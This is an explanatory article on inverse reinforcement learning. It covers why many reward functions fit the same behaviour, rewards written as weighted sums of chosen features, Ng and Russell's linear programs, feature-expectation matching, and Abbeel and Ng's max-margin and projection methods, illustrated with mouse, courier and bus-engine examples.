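# Writing Reward as a Weighted Sum of Features in Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Using Known Reward Estimates as Features

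## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores the situations an agent gets into, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave it a mathematical form that researchers still use.

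IRL is useful partly because reward functions are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the example of cars on a freeway where another car is trying to merge. A designer might give +1 for an action that brings the two cars' speeds closer together and −1 for one that moves them further apart. But this reward leaves out how much room the merging car needs in front and behind, and the designer would have to tune each added term against the others. Recordings of real drivers making the same merge already exist, and IRL can use them to infer a reward function. IRL also has scientific uses, such as helping a psychologist learn what a mouse in a maze is trying to get.

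Most classic IRL methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of a situation that the observer picks in advance. They make this strong assumption because many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

### Rewards, utilities and policies

Inverse reinforcement learning usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a reward function $R$. $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, regardless of what happened earlier. In the simplest version, the reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state, though in many papers it also depends on the action or the next state.

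A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting. It gives an action $\pi(s)$ for every state or, if the agent randomises, a probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ for every action. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the discounted total of its rewards is

$$U = R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

This total is the utility of the trajectory (reinforcement learning papers often say "return"). Discounting makes later rewards count for less: with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the utility that an agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$:

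$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t)\,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ \pi\Big].$$

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state.

Reward and utility are easy to confuse, and an observer who confuses them will draw bad inferences. Reward applies to a single step, while utility applies to the whole course of behaviour. A courier who rides ten minutes down an empty road to reach a street full of customers collects very little reward on the way but may still be maximising utility. So an observer can't conclude that a state has a high reward just because an agent enters it.

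### The inverse problem

In IRL the observer knows everything in the MDP except $R$, and has a record of the behaviour of an agent, called the demonstrator or, in many papers, the expert. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two forms of this record. In the generous form, the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy, including what it would do in states it never reaches. The more realistic form is a set of sampled trajectories, which reveal the policy only in the states the demonstrator visited.

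Inferring a reward from behaviour also requires an assumption about how the two are related. The simplest is that the demonstrator's policy is optimal for its true reward. People aren't optimal, and there are weaker assumptions, but this one shows the ambiguity most clearly. Even if the observer knows the full policy and the demonstrator makes no mistakes, the observer still can't uniquely determine the reward.

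Ng and Russell's central result states exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal when the number of states is finite. It takes two steps. With $n$ states, the rewards and the values are lists of $n$ numbers, and the policy's transitions form an $n \times n$ table $P_\pi$. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next, so

$$V^\pi = R + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R,$$

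where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix counts the discounted visits that the policy pays to each state.

The second step uses a fact about MDPs: a policy is optimal exactly when no one-off deviation pays. In each state, taking some other action $a$ once and then going back to $\pi$ must be no better than following $\pi$ throughout. The reward of the current state is the same either way and drops out, which leaves $P_\pi V^\pi \ge P_a V^\pi$ in every state. Substituting the expression for $V^\pi$ gives the condition:

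$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

The observer knows everything here except $R$, so each row is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, with one row for every state and every action the demonstrator did not choose there. The rewards that satisfy all of these inequalities form what is now called the feasible set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) still uses linear constraints to rule out candidate rewards, but it lets each demonstrator fall short of the optimum by a stated amount.

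A mouse lives in a cage with two rooms, and at each step it can stay or cross. It always crosses from the left room to the right and then stays there. The optimality condition gives the same inequality in both states, $R(\text{right}) \ge R(\text{left})$, and this is all we can infer about the reward from the mouse's policy. Rewards of 0 and 1 for left and right satisfy it, and so do 0 and 100, or −3 and −2.

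### Why so many rewards fit

A reward $R$ that is zero everywhere also satisfies the inequality, because the left side is then zero for every policy and environment. Every policy earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including the one the observer saw. Any other constant reward also works, because the demonstrator collects it whatever it does.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, picture the inequalities as points in space and sort IRL problems by where the points lie around the origin. One of their cases, a policy that no non-zero reward makes optimal, can't arise, because a non-zero constant reward makes every policy optimal. But there are policies that only constant rewards fit. Suppose the mouse crosses to the other room on every step. For crossing to be optimal from both rooms, each room must be worth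 at least as much as the other, so their rewards must be equal. If the observer had also allowed rewards for actions, they could have explained the behaviour by saying that the mouse likes crossing. The explanations an observer can find therefore depend on the kinds of reward function the observer considers.

Constant rewards are one of three sources of ambiguity that Amin and Singh separate. Another is that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant in every state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, as they prove. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) discusses a less obvious change of this sort, potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each step from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function that assigns numbers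 to states. In the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory, these additions cancel in pairs until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. This term depends only on where the agent started, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The third source is the serious one, because it involves rewards that describe different preferences. Amin and Singh draw a grid in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps a second square $y$ has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest path to $x$. Both rewards produce the same behaviour.

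Infinitely many rewards remain feasible however many demonstrations the observer collects, as Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) note in *Reward Compatibility*. Changing the environment can help narrow them down. If someone moves the walls so that $x$ is eleven steps away and $y$ only four, an agent that goes to $y$ gives the observer new information. Amin and Singh show that an observer who could redesign the transitions at will could determine the reward, up to scale and a constant, using a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. They also tested observation in a single environment, using 10 × 10 grids in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried left an error of more than 5 on the worst square. A psychologist can usually move the walls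 of a maze, but an observer of drivers or couriers mostly can't change the streets.

Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward in the feasible set that maximises the gap in value between the demonstrator's action and the next best one, summed over the states, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards, weighted by $\lambda$. The gap favours rewards that make the demonstrator's actions clearly best, and the penalty favours simple rewards. In the two-room cage, with rewards limited to the range from −1 to 1, this rule gives 1 to the right room and −1 to the left whenever $\lambda$ is below 2. Above 2 it returns the all-zero reward again. The rule may well be sensible, but it is the observer's choice of rule, and not the mouse's behaviour, that makes the dislike of the left room exactly as strong as the liking for the right.

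### Learning what the demonstrator wants, and acting as well as it does

How much this matters depends on the observer's goal. Ramachandran and Amir give two motives for IRL. One is to learn the reward for its own sake, as when eliciting a person's preferences. The other is apprenticeship, where the observer uses the reward to find a policy that does as well as the demonstrator's.

The second aim is easier to meet. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result for that purpose. An apprentice, for example, behaves the same whether its reward is in dollars or cents. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) guaranteed performance close to the expert's without guaranteeing that their method would find the expert's reward. Still, the apprentice can't plan with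 just any reward in the feasible set. A reward is in the set if the demonstrator's policy is among the best under it, so the set includes the all-zero reward, under which every policy is equally good.

The two aims also call for different measures of success. Arora and Doshi consider several measures. Comparing the values of the learned and true rewards is misleading, because a rescaled reward looks far off but produces identical behaviour, while two rewards that differ in a few states can produce very different behaviour. Counting the states in which the learned policy picks the demonstrator's action isn't much better, since one wrong action in a critical state may ruin the task. They settle on the loss in value, measured with the true reward, when the learned policy replaces the demonstrator's. This is a good test of an apprentice, but researchers can use it only where they already know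 the true reward, and a learner with zero loss may still have badly misread what the demonstrator wants.

As long as nothing in the environment changes, an apprentice can live with that misreading. Take a courier who can deliver parcels by three routes:

| Route | Parcels delivered | Close passes by pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the courier takes route B every day. One reward function that fits this behaviour gives routes A, B and C utilities of 2, 3 and 1, and another gives them 1, 3 and 2. An apprentice that plans with either will also take route B. If roadworks close route B, the apprentice takes route A under the first reward and rides close past two pedestrians, while under the second it takes route C and delivers only one parcel. The courier prefers one of these routes to the other, but watching the courier take route B, for any number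 of days, would not show which.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study the general problem that rewards consistent with the observed behaviour can recommend different policies in a new environment. Some existing methods plan with the first feasible reward they find, which may not be the true one. Others guard against the worst feasible reward and can be too cautious. A third group averages over the feasible rewards, which requires a prior, a judgement of how plausible each reward was before any behaviour was observed. Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before any behaviour is observed, even though it treats all those rewards as equally likely. They construct priors that avoid this bias, but an observer still can't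 learn from an unbiased prior how much this particular courier cares about pedestrians.

In the courier's case, the reward function can assign a separate number to every stretch of every street. A reward of 1 for each street on route B and 0 for every other street fits the courier's behaviour perfectly, but it doesn't rank A against C. To rank them, the observer has to assume that the rewards of different streets are related, for instance that a parcel counts for the same wherever the courier delivers it. Such an assumption may be false, and it rules out most of the feasible set before the observer has looked at any behaviour. But without some restriction of this kind, the courier's behaviour on one route is no evidence about the others. For problems with too many states to list, Ng and Russell considered only rewards that are linear combinations of functions chosen beforehand.

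## Reward as a weighted sum of chosen features

With $k$ features, the reward of a state is

$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s) = w\cdot\phi(s).$$

Each feature $\phi_i$ is a function that assigns a number to a state, such as how many parcels the courier delivers there. The weight $w_i$ is the amount that one unit of the feature adds to the reward, or subtracts from it if the weight is negative. The observer has to learn only the $k$ weights, however many states there are.

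If the reward depends on what the agent does as well as where it is, the features take the action as a second input, and the reward is $R(s,a) = w\cdot\phi(s,a)$. An observer would need this form to say that the mouse in the two-room cage likes crossing. The feature would be 1 when the mouse crosses and 0 when it stays.

### What a weighted sum can express

The sum is linear in the weights, but the features can be any functions of the state. Suppose a driver prefers to travel at 50 km/h and dislikes a speed $v$ more the further it is from 50. One reward that describes this is $-(v-50)^2 = -v^2 + 100v - 2500$, a weighted sum of the features $v^2$, $v$ and the constant 1. An observer whose only feature was $v$ could represent a preference for higher or lower speeds, but not for a moderate speed.

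With the right features, a weighted sum can express any reward over a finite set of states. If each state has its own indicator feature, which is 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, the weight on each feature can be set to the reward of its state.

The restriction comes from using fewer features than states. With two features on a map of a thousand street corners, the possible rewards form only a two-dimensional subspace of the thousand-dimensional space of reward tables. This subspace is the span of the features, and the observer cannot infer a reward outside it, whatever the behaviour. The benefit is that behaviour in one place becomes evidence about other places, because any two corners with the same feature values must have the same reward. No choice of features rules out the all-zero reward, because the observer can set all the weights to zero.

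### What the courier's choice implies

Let the courier's two features be parcels delivered, with weight $w_1$, and close passes by pedestrians, with weight $w_2$. Leaving discounting aside, the utility of a route is the weighted total of its features:

| Route | Parcels | Close passes | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | $4w_1 + 2w_2$ |
| B | 3 | 0 | $3w_1$ |
| C | 1 | 0 | $w_1$ |

The courier takes route B. If that choice is optimal, B must be at least as good as C, so $3w_1 \ge w_1$, and $w_1$ can't be negative. It must also be at least as good as A:

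$$3w_1 \ge 4w_1 + 2w_2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_2 \le -\tfrac{1}{2}w_1.$$

If the courier values parcels at all, one close pass costs at least half a parcel. (If $w_1$ is zero, the courier cares only about avoiding pedestrians, and B and C are equally good.)

This is much more than the observer could learn with a separate reward for every street. For example, a route in a part of town where nobody has ever seen the courier might have four parcels and three close passes. The passes reduce its reward by at least the value of one and a half parcels, so the route is worth at most two and a half parcels, and the courier should prefer B. But the observer can't tell from the inequality whether the courier would choose A or C when roadworks close route B. Route A beats route C if $4w_1 + 2w_2 > w_1$, that is, if the penalty for a close pass is less than the value of one and a half parcels. The courier's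 choice of B is compatible with a penalty of one parcel and with a penalty of ten.

Another choice could settle whether the courier prefers A or C. Suppose a new route opens with four parcels and one close pass, and the courier switches to it from B. Then $4w_1 + w_2 \ge 3w_1$, so the penalty for a close pass is at most the reward for one parcel. The penalty now lies between the reward for half a parcel and the reward for one, so the observer can infer that the courier would take A if only A and C were open, without having seen the courier choose between them.

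### Ng and Russell's linear program

Real problems have far more inequalities than this, so the observer needs a procedure for finding weights that satisfy them. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a method for the case where the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy but there are too many states to list. The method is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which computers can solve efficiently even when it is large.

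The method relies on the fact that if the reward is a weighted sum, so is the value. Let $V_i^\pi(s)$ be the value of the policy $\pi$ if feature $i$ were the whole reward. For the courier, $V_1^\pi(s)$ would be the expected discounted number of parcels delivered from street $s$ onwards. Weights pass through sums and expectations unchanged, so

$$V^\pi(s) = w_1V_1^\pi(s) + w_2V_2^\pi(s) + \dots + w_kV_k^\pi(s).$$

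The observer knows the policy, the transitions and the features, and can therefore compute every $V_i^\pi$ before knowing a single weight.

The policy is optimal when no one-off deviation pays. For each feature, let $\Delta_i(s,a)$ be the expected value of $V_i^\pi$ in the next state if the agent follows $\pi$ in $s$, minus the same quantity if it takes action $a$ instead. The optimality condition becomes

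$$w_1\Delta_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\Delta_k(s,a) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

These inequalities are linear in the weights, like the courier's. An infinite state space produces infinitely many of them, so Ng and Russell checked them only at a large finite sample of states, $S_0$.

Restricting the reward to a few features creates a further difficulty, which Vaidyanath, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a walkthrough of the paper, explains. There may be no reward in the span, apart from trivial ones, that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore let the weights violate some of the inequalities, at a price. The program is

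$$\text{maximise}\quad \sum_{s\in S_0}\ \min_{a\ne\pi(s)}\ p\Big(\sum_i w_i\Delta_i(s,a)\Big) \quad\text{subject to } |w_i|\le 1,$$

where $p(x) = x$ if $x$ is positive or zero and $p(x) = 2x$ if $x$ is negative. In each sampled state, the program compares the demonstrator's action with the best alternative. A margin in the demonstrator's favour counts once, and a margin against counts double. The problem stays linear because $p(x)$ is just the smaller of $x$ and $2x$.

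Ng and Russell chose the factor of 2 heuristically, as Choi and Kim (2011) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*. With this factor, the program can accept a violation of size 1 in one state if that gains more than 2 elsewhere, so its answer may fail to make the demonstrator's policy optimal even when other weights in the allowed range would.

The weights must be bounded because doubling every weight doubles every margin, so the program would otherwise have no maximum. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change behaviour, but bounding each weight separately also affects the ratios between the weights, which the observer wants to know.

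In the courier's case, the margin of B over A is $-w_1 - 2w_2$, and the margin of B over C is $2w_1$. Ng and Russell's rule maximises the smaller of the two, which gives $w_1 = \tfrac{2}{3}$ and $w_2 = -1$. A close pass then cancels the reward from one and a half parcels. Routes A and C have equal reward under these weights, so the learned reward can't be used to choose between them when B closes.

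Choi and Kim had more success with the sum of the margins over all alternatives than with the smallest margin, which may fail when several policies are optimal. For the courier, the sum gives $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$. One close pass now cancels the reward for one parcel, and the courier should take route A when B closes. Suppose the observer then divides parcels by 4 and close passes by 2, so that both features run from 0 to 1, as Choi and Kim assume. The sum again gives weights of 1 and −1, but each parcel adds only 1/4 to the reward and each close pass subtracts 1/2. One close pass therefore cancels the reward for two parcels, and the courier should take route C.

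The courier behaved the same way in all three calculations, and only the units changed between the last two. All three answers satisfy the inequality, which requires only that the penalty for a close pass be at least half the value of a parcel. The behaviour supports the inequality, but the exact figure comes from the observer's rule and units. Arora and Doshi list sensitivity to such prior choices among the main challenges of IRL, and cite a proof by Neu and Szepesvári that IRL's accuracy is closely tied to how the observer scales the features.

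### From a known policy to recorded trips

Ng and Russell's method for recorded trajectories keeps the weighted sum but compares whole policies from a fixed starting state, rather than comparing them state by state. To estimate the value of the demonstrator's policy, the observer computes the discounted total of each feature along each trajectory, averages these totals across trajectories, and takes the weighted sum of the averages. The averages are estimates of what later papers call feature expectations.

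The procedure then alternates between finding weights and finding policies. It starts with a random policy and uses a linear program to find weights, again between −1 and 1, that maximise the margin by which the demonstrator outperforms that policy. Next it computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to a list. The linear program then maximises the sum of the demonstrator's margins over every policy on the list, with the same double penalty for negative margins. The loop ends when the observer is satisfied with the reward.

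If a rival policy collects more reward than the demonstrator, the current weights are wrong. For example, if the weights penalize close passes too lightly, the best policy for them rides past many pedestrians and scores higher than the real courier, so the next linear program tends to increase the penalty. The drawback is that the observer must solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in every round. Vaidyanath points out that the observer no longer needs an explicit table of transition probabilities, provided it can simulate trajectories and find an optimal policy for any reward.

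### Two experiments with bell-shaped features

Ng and Russell tested the version for known policies on the mountain-car problem, in which a car must reach the top of a hill in as few steps as possible. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the true reward is −1 per step until the car arrives. They divided the continuous state space into a 120 × 120 grid to model the transitions, and used about 5,000 sampled states in the linear program. The features were 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped (Gaussian) functions of the car's position. Each is highest at its own centre and falls towards zero on either side, so a weighted sum of them can approximate almost any smooth function of position.

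The program therefore had to find 26 weights instead of the 14,400 rewards in a full table. Leaving velocity out of the features mattered more. When a car reverses up one slope to gather speed for the other, an observer might conclude that it is rewarded for going fast, or for being on the far slope. Features based only on position rule out a reward for speed from the start. That was right in this case, because the true reward depends only on whether the car has reached the top. But the experimenters had set that reward themselves, and an observer of a real driver would have to guess whether speed was part of the reward.

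The test of the trajectory method used a square with sides of length 1. Each action moved the agent 0.2 in the intended direction, with some noise. The true reward was 1 inside a square with sides of 0.2 in one corner, and 0 everywhere else. The features were again bell-shaped, but in two dimensions. No finite sum of smooth bumps can reproduce a square with sharp edges, so the true reward lay outside the span of the features. The method still found reasonable solutions. This is encouraging, but the task was easy for these features because a cluster of bumps in the rewarded corner comes close to the true reward and leads the agent to the same place.

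### Choosing features means choosing a question

With features like these, the observer tries to infer where the agent wants to be. Most applications use more meaningful features. According to Arora and Doshi, each feature should model one facet of the demonstrator's preferences, and the set should cover all the facets and distinguish between them. In one well-known application they describe, researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

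Features also discard detail. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of storing a car's average speed instead of its location at every time step. This assumes that the driver has no preference between two drives with the same average speed, and no recording can show that this assumption is wrong. The same problem arises when the observer leaves something out entirely, such as the hills on the courier's routes.

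Merging two features is a less visible decision of this kind. Suppose the observer replaces parcels and close passes with a single score, parcels minus close passes. Routes A, B and C score 2, 3 and 1, and the courier's choice of B shows only that the weight on the score is positive. The observer can report that the courier wants a high score, but the definition of the score already assumes that one close pass cancels out one parcel. A more damaging choice of score is parcels minus a quarter of the close passes, which gives the routes 3.5, 3 and 1. A positive weight makes A the best route and a negative weight makes C the best, so only a weight of zero fits the courier's choice. The observer then concludes that the courier doesn't care about anything, even though the courier has definite preferences.

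Splitting a feature has the opposite effect. Suppose the observer counts fast and slow passes separately, and route A has one of each. The choice of B over A now implies that the combined penalty for the two passes is at least as large as the reward for one parcel. It doesn't show how that penalty divides between them, and the courier might even enjoy fast passes if slow ones are bad enough. To separate the weights, the observer needs to see choices between routes that differ in their mix of fast and slow passes. Finer features can capture more detailed preferences, but the observer can learn their weights only if the demonstrator's behaviour varies enough.

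### The same form in economics

Economists were estimating weights of this kind from behaviour before IRL had a name. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust chose the case because it was simple and concrete enough to show how to estimate the parameters of a sequential decision problem.

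Each month Zurcher sees an engine's mileage and decides whether to keep the engine or replace it. Shum's *Lecture notes* on the paper explain that replacement has a fixed cost now but lowers maintenance costs later, and that the best policy is to replace the engine once its mileage passes some critical level. Written as a weighted sum, Zurcher's reward has two features: $\phi_1$ is the mileage if he keeps the engine and 0 if he replaces it, and $\phi_2$ is 1 if he replaces it and 0 if he keeps it. Both weights should be negative. EconIRL, a software library that includes Rust-style data, estimates the same two quantities, the rise in operating cost with mileage and the cost of replacement, using 90 mileage levels and a discount factor of 0.9999.

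If Zurcher always replaced engines at exactly the critical mileage, we could infer only the ratio of the two weights from his behaviour, as with the courier. Rust's model also adds random shocks to each option, so the probability of replacement rises smoothly with mileage, as one would expect of a real maintenance manager.

The features in this model come from a theory of what a bus company pays for, so the weights are easy to interpret. But the linear form still relies on assumptions, such as that each extra mile adds the same amount to the operating cost whether the engine is nearly new or nearly worn out.

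### When preferences don't add up

Decision analysts have studied when a sum is the right form. They help people choose between options that differ in several respects, such as a house's price, size and distance from work, which they call attributes. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is a standard text, and Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, draws on it to teach the subject to engineers. The additive form, as *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, another set of course slides, gives it, is

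$$u(x) = k_1u_1(x_1) + k_2u_2(x_2) + \dots + k_Nu_N(x_N),$$

where each $u_i$ scores one attribute from 0 to 1 and the weights $k_i$ are positive or zero and sum to 1. The weights in IRL can be negative, since the observer may not know in advance whether the demonstrator likes a feature or dislikes it. Otherwise the form is the same.

Mutual preferential independence is one condition that justifies a sum. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) defines it as the requirement that trade-offs among any subset of the attributes not depend on the levels of the others. For example, a courier who would accept one close pass for two extra parcels on flat streets must accept the same exchange on hilly ones. If there are at least three attributes and some technical conditions hold, mutual preferential independence guarantees that a sum can rank outcomes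 correctly when the person knows what each option will bring.

Measuring how much better one outcome is than another takes assumptions about strength of preference that a correct ranking does not need. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) cites published applications that never mention these assumptions and justify an additive function by preferential independence alone. IRL also needs more than a ranking, because an agent in an MDP chooses between actions with uncertain results, and the observer assumes that it maximises expected utility.

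For gambles the condition is additive independence, which means that only the chances of each attribute's levels matter, and not how the levels combine. Suppose the courier faces two gambles, each decided by a fair coin:

- Gamble 1 gives either 4 parcels and 2 close passes, or 1 parcel and none.
- Gamble 2 gives either 4 parcels and no close passes, or 1 parcel and 2 close passes.

Both gambles offer an even chance of 4 parcels or 1, and an even chance of 2 close passes or none. Any weights on the two features give both gambles the same expected utility, $2.5w_1 + w_2$, so a courier with a reward of this form is indifferent between them. But suppose the employer dismisses couriers only if they have few parcels and close passes on the same day. The courier will then prefer gamble 1, and no weights on parcels and close passes can represent that preference.

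Decision analysts can respond with a more flexible formula. Keeney (1971), in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, derived general forms from a weaker condition, utility independence, under which a person's preferences among gambles on one attribute don't depend on the level of another. The additive form is a special case. For two attributes, the slides give the version

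$$u(x_1,x_2) = g(x_1) + h(x_1)\,u_2(x_2),$$

in which $h$ lets the importance of the second attribute change with the first. If $x_1$ is parcels and $x_2$ is close passes, a large $h$ on days with few parcels describes the courier who fears dismissal.

An observer doing IRL can still write the reward as a weighted sum by adding a third feature to capture the fear of dismissal. This feature equals 1 if the day ends with fewer than two parcels and at least one close pass. The state then has to include the day's running totals, because the reward no longer depends only on the courier's current street. The observer also has to think of the interaction beforehand or include every combination that might matter. For the helicopter pilot's 24 features, including just the pairwise products would add 276 weights.

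## Feature expectations and what matching them guarantees

A weighted sum can't describe every preference, but where it does describe the reward, it divides the value of a policy into two parts. One part is the weights, which the observer doesn't know. The other is how much of each feature the policy collects, which the observer can measure. Let $V(\pi)$ be the value of a policy averaged over the states in which it may start. Then

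$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\Big] = w\cdot\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big] = w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

By linearity, the weights move outside the expectation, as in Ng and Russell's linear program, leaving $\mu(\pi)$, the list of the policy's $k$ feature expectations. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, find the name "feature expectations" somewhat misleading because the numbers are discounted totals, not averages per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a feature that equals 1 at every step has a total of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$.

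Take the mouse in the two-room cage, with one feature that is 1 in the left room and another that is 1 in the right room. If the mouse starts on the left, crosses and stays, its feature expectations are 1 and 9. If it never crosses, they are 10 and 0. With weights of −1 and 1, the two policies are worth 8 and −10. (When researchers compute these totals separately for every starting state and action, they call them successor features.)

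An observer with only recorded trajectories estimates these totals by averaging over the trajectories, as Ng and Russell did. The recordings are finite, but discounting keeps the resulting error small. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a feature between 0 and 1, everything after the first 44 steps adds less than 0.1 to the total.

### Close feature expectations mean close values

Abbeel and Ng scale the features to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1. Suppose an apprentice has a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, $\mu_E$. Then for any allowed weights $w$,

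$$|V(\tilde\pi) - V(\pi_E)| = |w\cdot(\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E)| \le \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2$$

$$\le 1\cdot\epsilon = \epsilon.$$

The first line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The second line uses the fact that the length of $w$ is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

The proof holds for every allowed $w$, so the apprentice does nearly as well as the demonstrator under the true weights without having to identify them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) therefore recasts the practical problem as a search for a policy with matching feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) add in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that matching is necessary as well as sufficient. If two couriers do equally well under every set of weights,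 they do equally well when only parcels count, so they deliver the same expected number of parcels. The same argument applies to every other feature.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a tighter bound for when the absolute values of the weights sum to 1. The apprentice's loss is then at most its largest gap from the demonstrator on any single feature, because the worst case puts all the weight on that feature. If the apprentice misses the demonstrator's totals by 0.6 on one feature and 0.8 on another, the Euclidean distance between their totals is 1, but the loss can't exceed 0.8.

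### The max-margin method

An apprentice can't find a matching policy by trying them all. A grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions has $4^{16384}$ deterministic policies, a number with almost 10,000 digits. Abbeel and Ng instead build up a short list of policies, in a loop much like Ng and Russell's method for recorded trajectories:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weight vector, of length at most 1, that gives the demonstrator the largest possible margin $t$ over the best policy on the list.
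3. If $t$ is no more than $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. Compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Ng and Russell maximised a sum of margins and bounded each weight separately. Here the bound applies to the length of the whole weight vector, which makes step 2 a quadratic program instead of a linear one. Support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier, solve the same problem to find the widest gap between two groups of points. In this case, one group is the policies on the list and the other contains only the demonstrator.

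When the loop stops, for any allowed weights, at least one policy on the list is at most $\epsilon$ worse than the demonstrator. This holds for the true weights too, but the apprentice doesn't know them, so it can't tell which policy is good enough. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person could look through the policies and choose an acceptable one; the alternative is to mix them.

A mixed policy picks one policy at random at the start, with fixed probabilities, and follows it throughout. Its feature expectations are the average of its components' feature expectations, weighted by those probabilities. A courier who takes route A on half the days and route C on the rest averages 2.5 parcels and 1 close pass. The apprentice computes the mix whose feature expectations come closest to the demonstrator's. The stopping rule ensures the remaining distance is at most $\epsilon$, so the two-line proof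 applies to the mix. The mix needs at most $k+1$ policies from the list, however long the list is.

A mix of policies may match the demonstrator's feature expectations and still behave quite differently. An apprentice that stays at home on half of all days and takes route A on the others averages two parcels and one close pass a day. A courier who delivers two parcels and makes one close pass every day has the same averages, so the two have equal expected reward under any weights on these features. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) sets a stricter target. It looks for policies that reproduce the demonstrator's whole distribution of returns, whatever the weights on the known features, but the set of policies to search may become very large.

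The random choice at the start is also avoidable. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) shows how to turn any mix of policies into a single policy with the same feature expectations. In each state, the single policy chooses actions in proportion to the discounted number of times the component policies take them there, averaged across the mix. Suppose a mix gives equal weight to two policies. In discounted terms, one reaches a junction nine times and always turns left, while the other reaches it once and turns right. The single policy then turns left there with probability 0.9.

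Syed and colleagues also call the features "basis reward functions", because each could serve as a reward on its own. If there is a separate feature for every action in every state, the feature expectations are the discounted counts of how often each action is taken in each state. Matching them exactly then means copying the demonstrator's behaviour in every state the demonstrator visits.

### The projection method

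Abbeel and Ng's simpler version, the projection method, does without the quadratic program in step 2. It keeps track of a single point $\bar\mu$, the feature expectations of the current mix, and takes the arrow from that point to the demonstrator as its weights:

$$w = \mu_E - \bar\mu.$$

After finding the best policy for these weights, the method draws a line from $\bar\mu$ to the new policy's feature expectations. It then moves $\bar\mu$ to the point on that line nearest to $\mu_E$, and stops once $\bar\mu$ is within $\epsilon$ of $\mu_E$.

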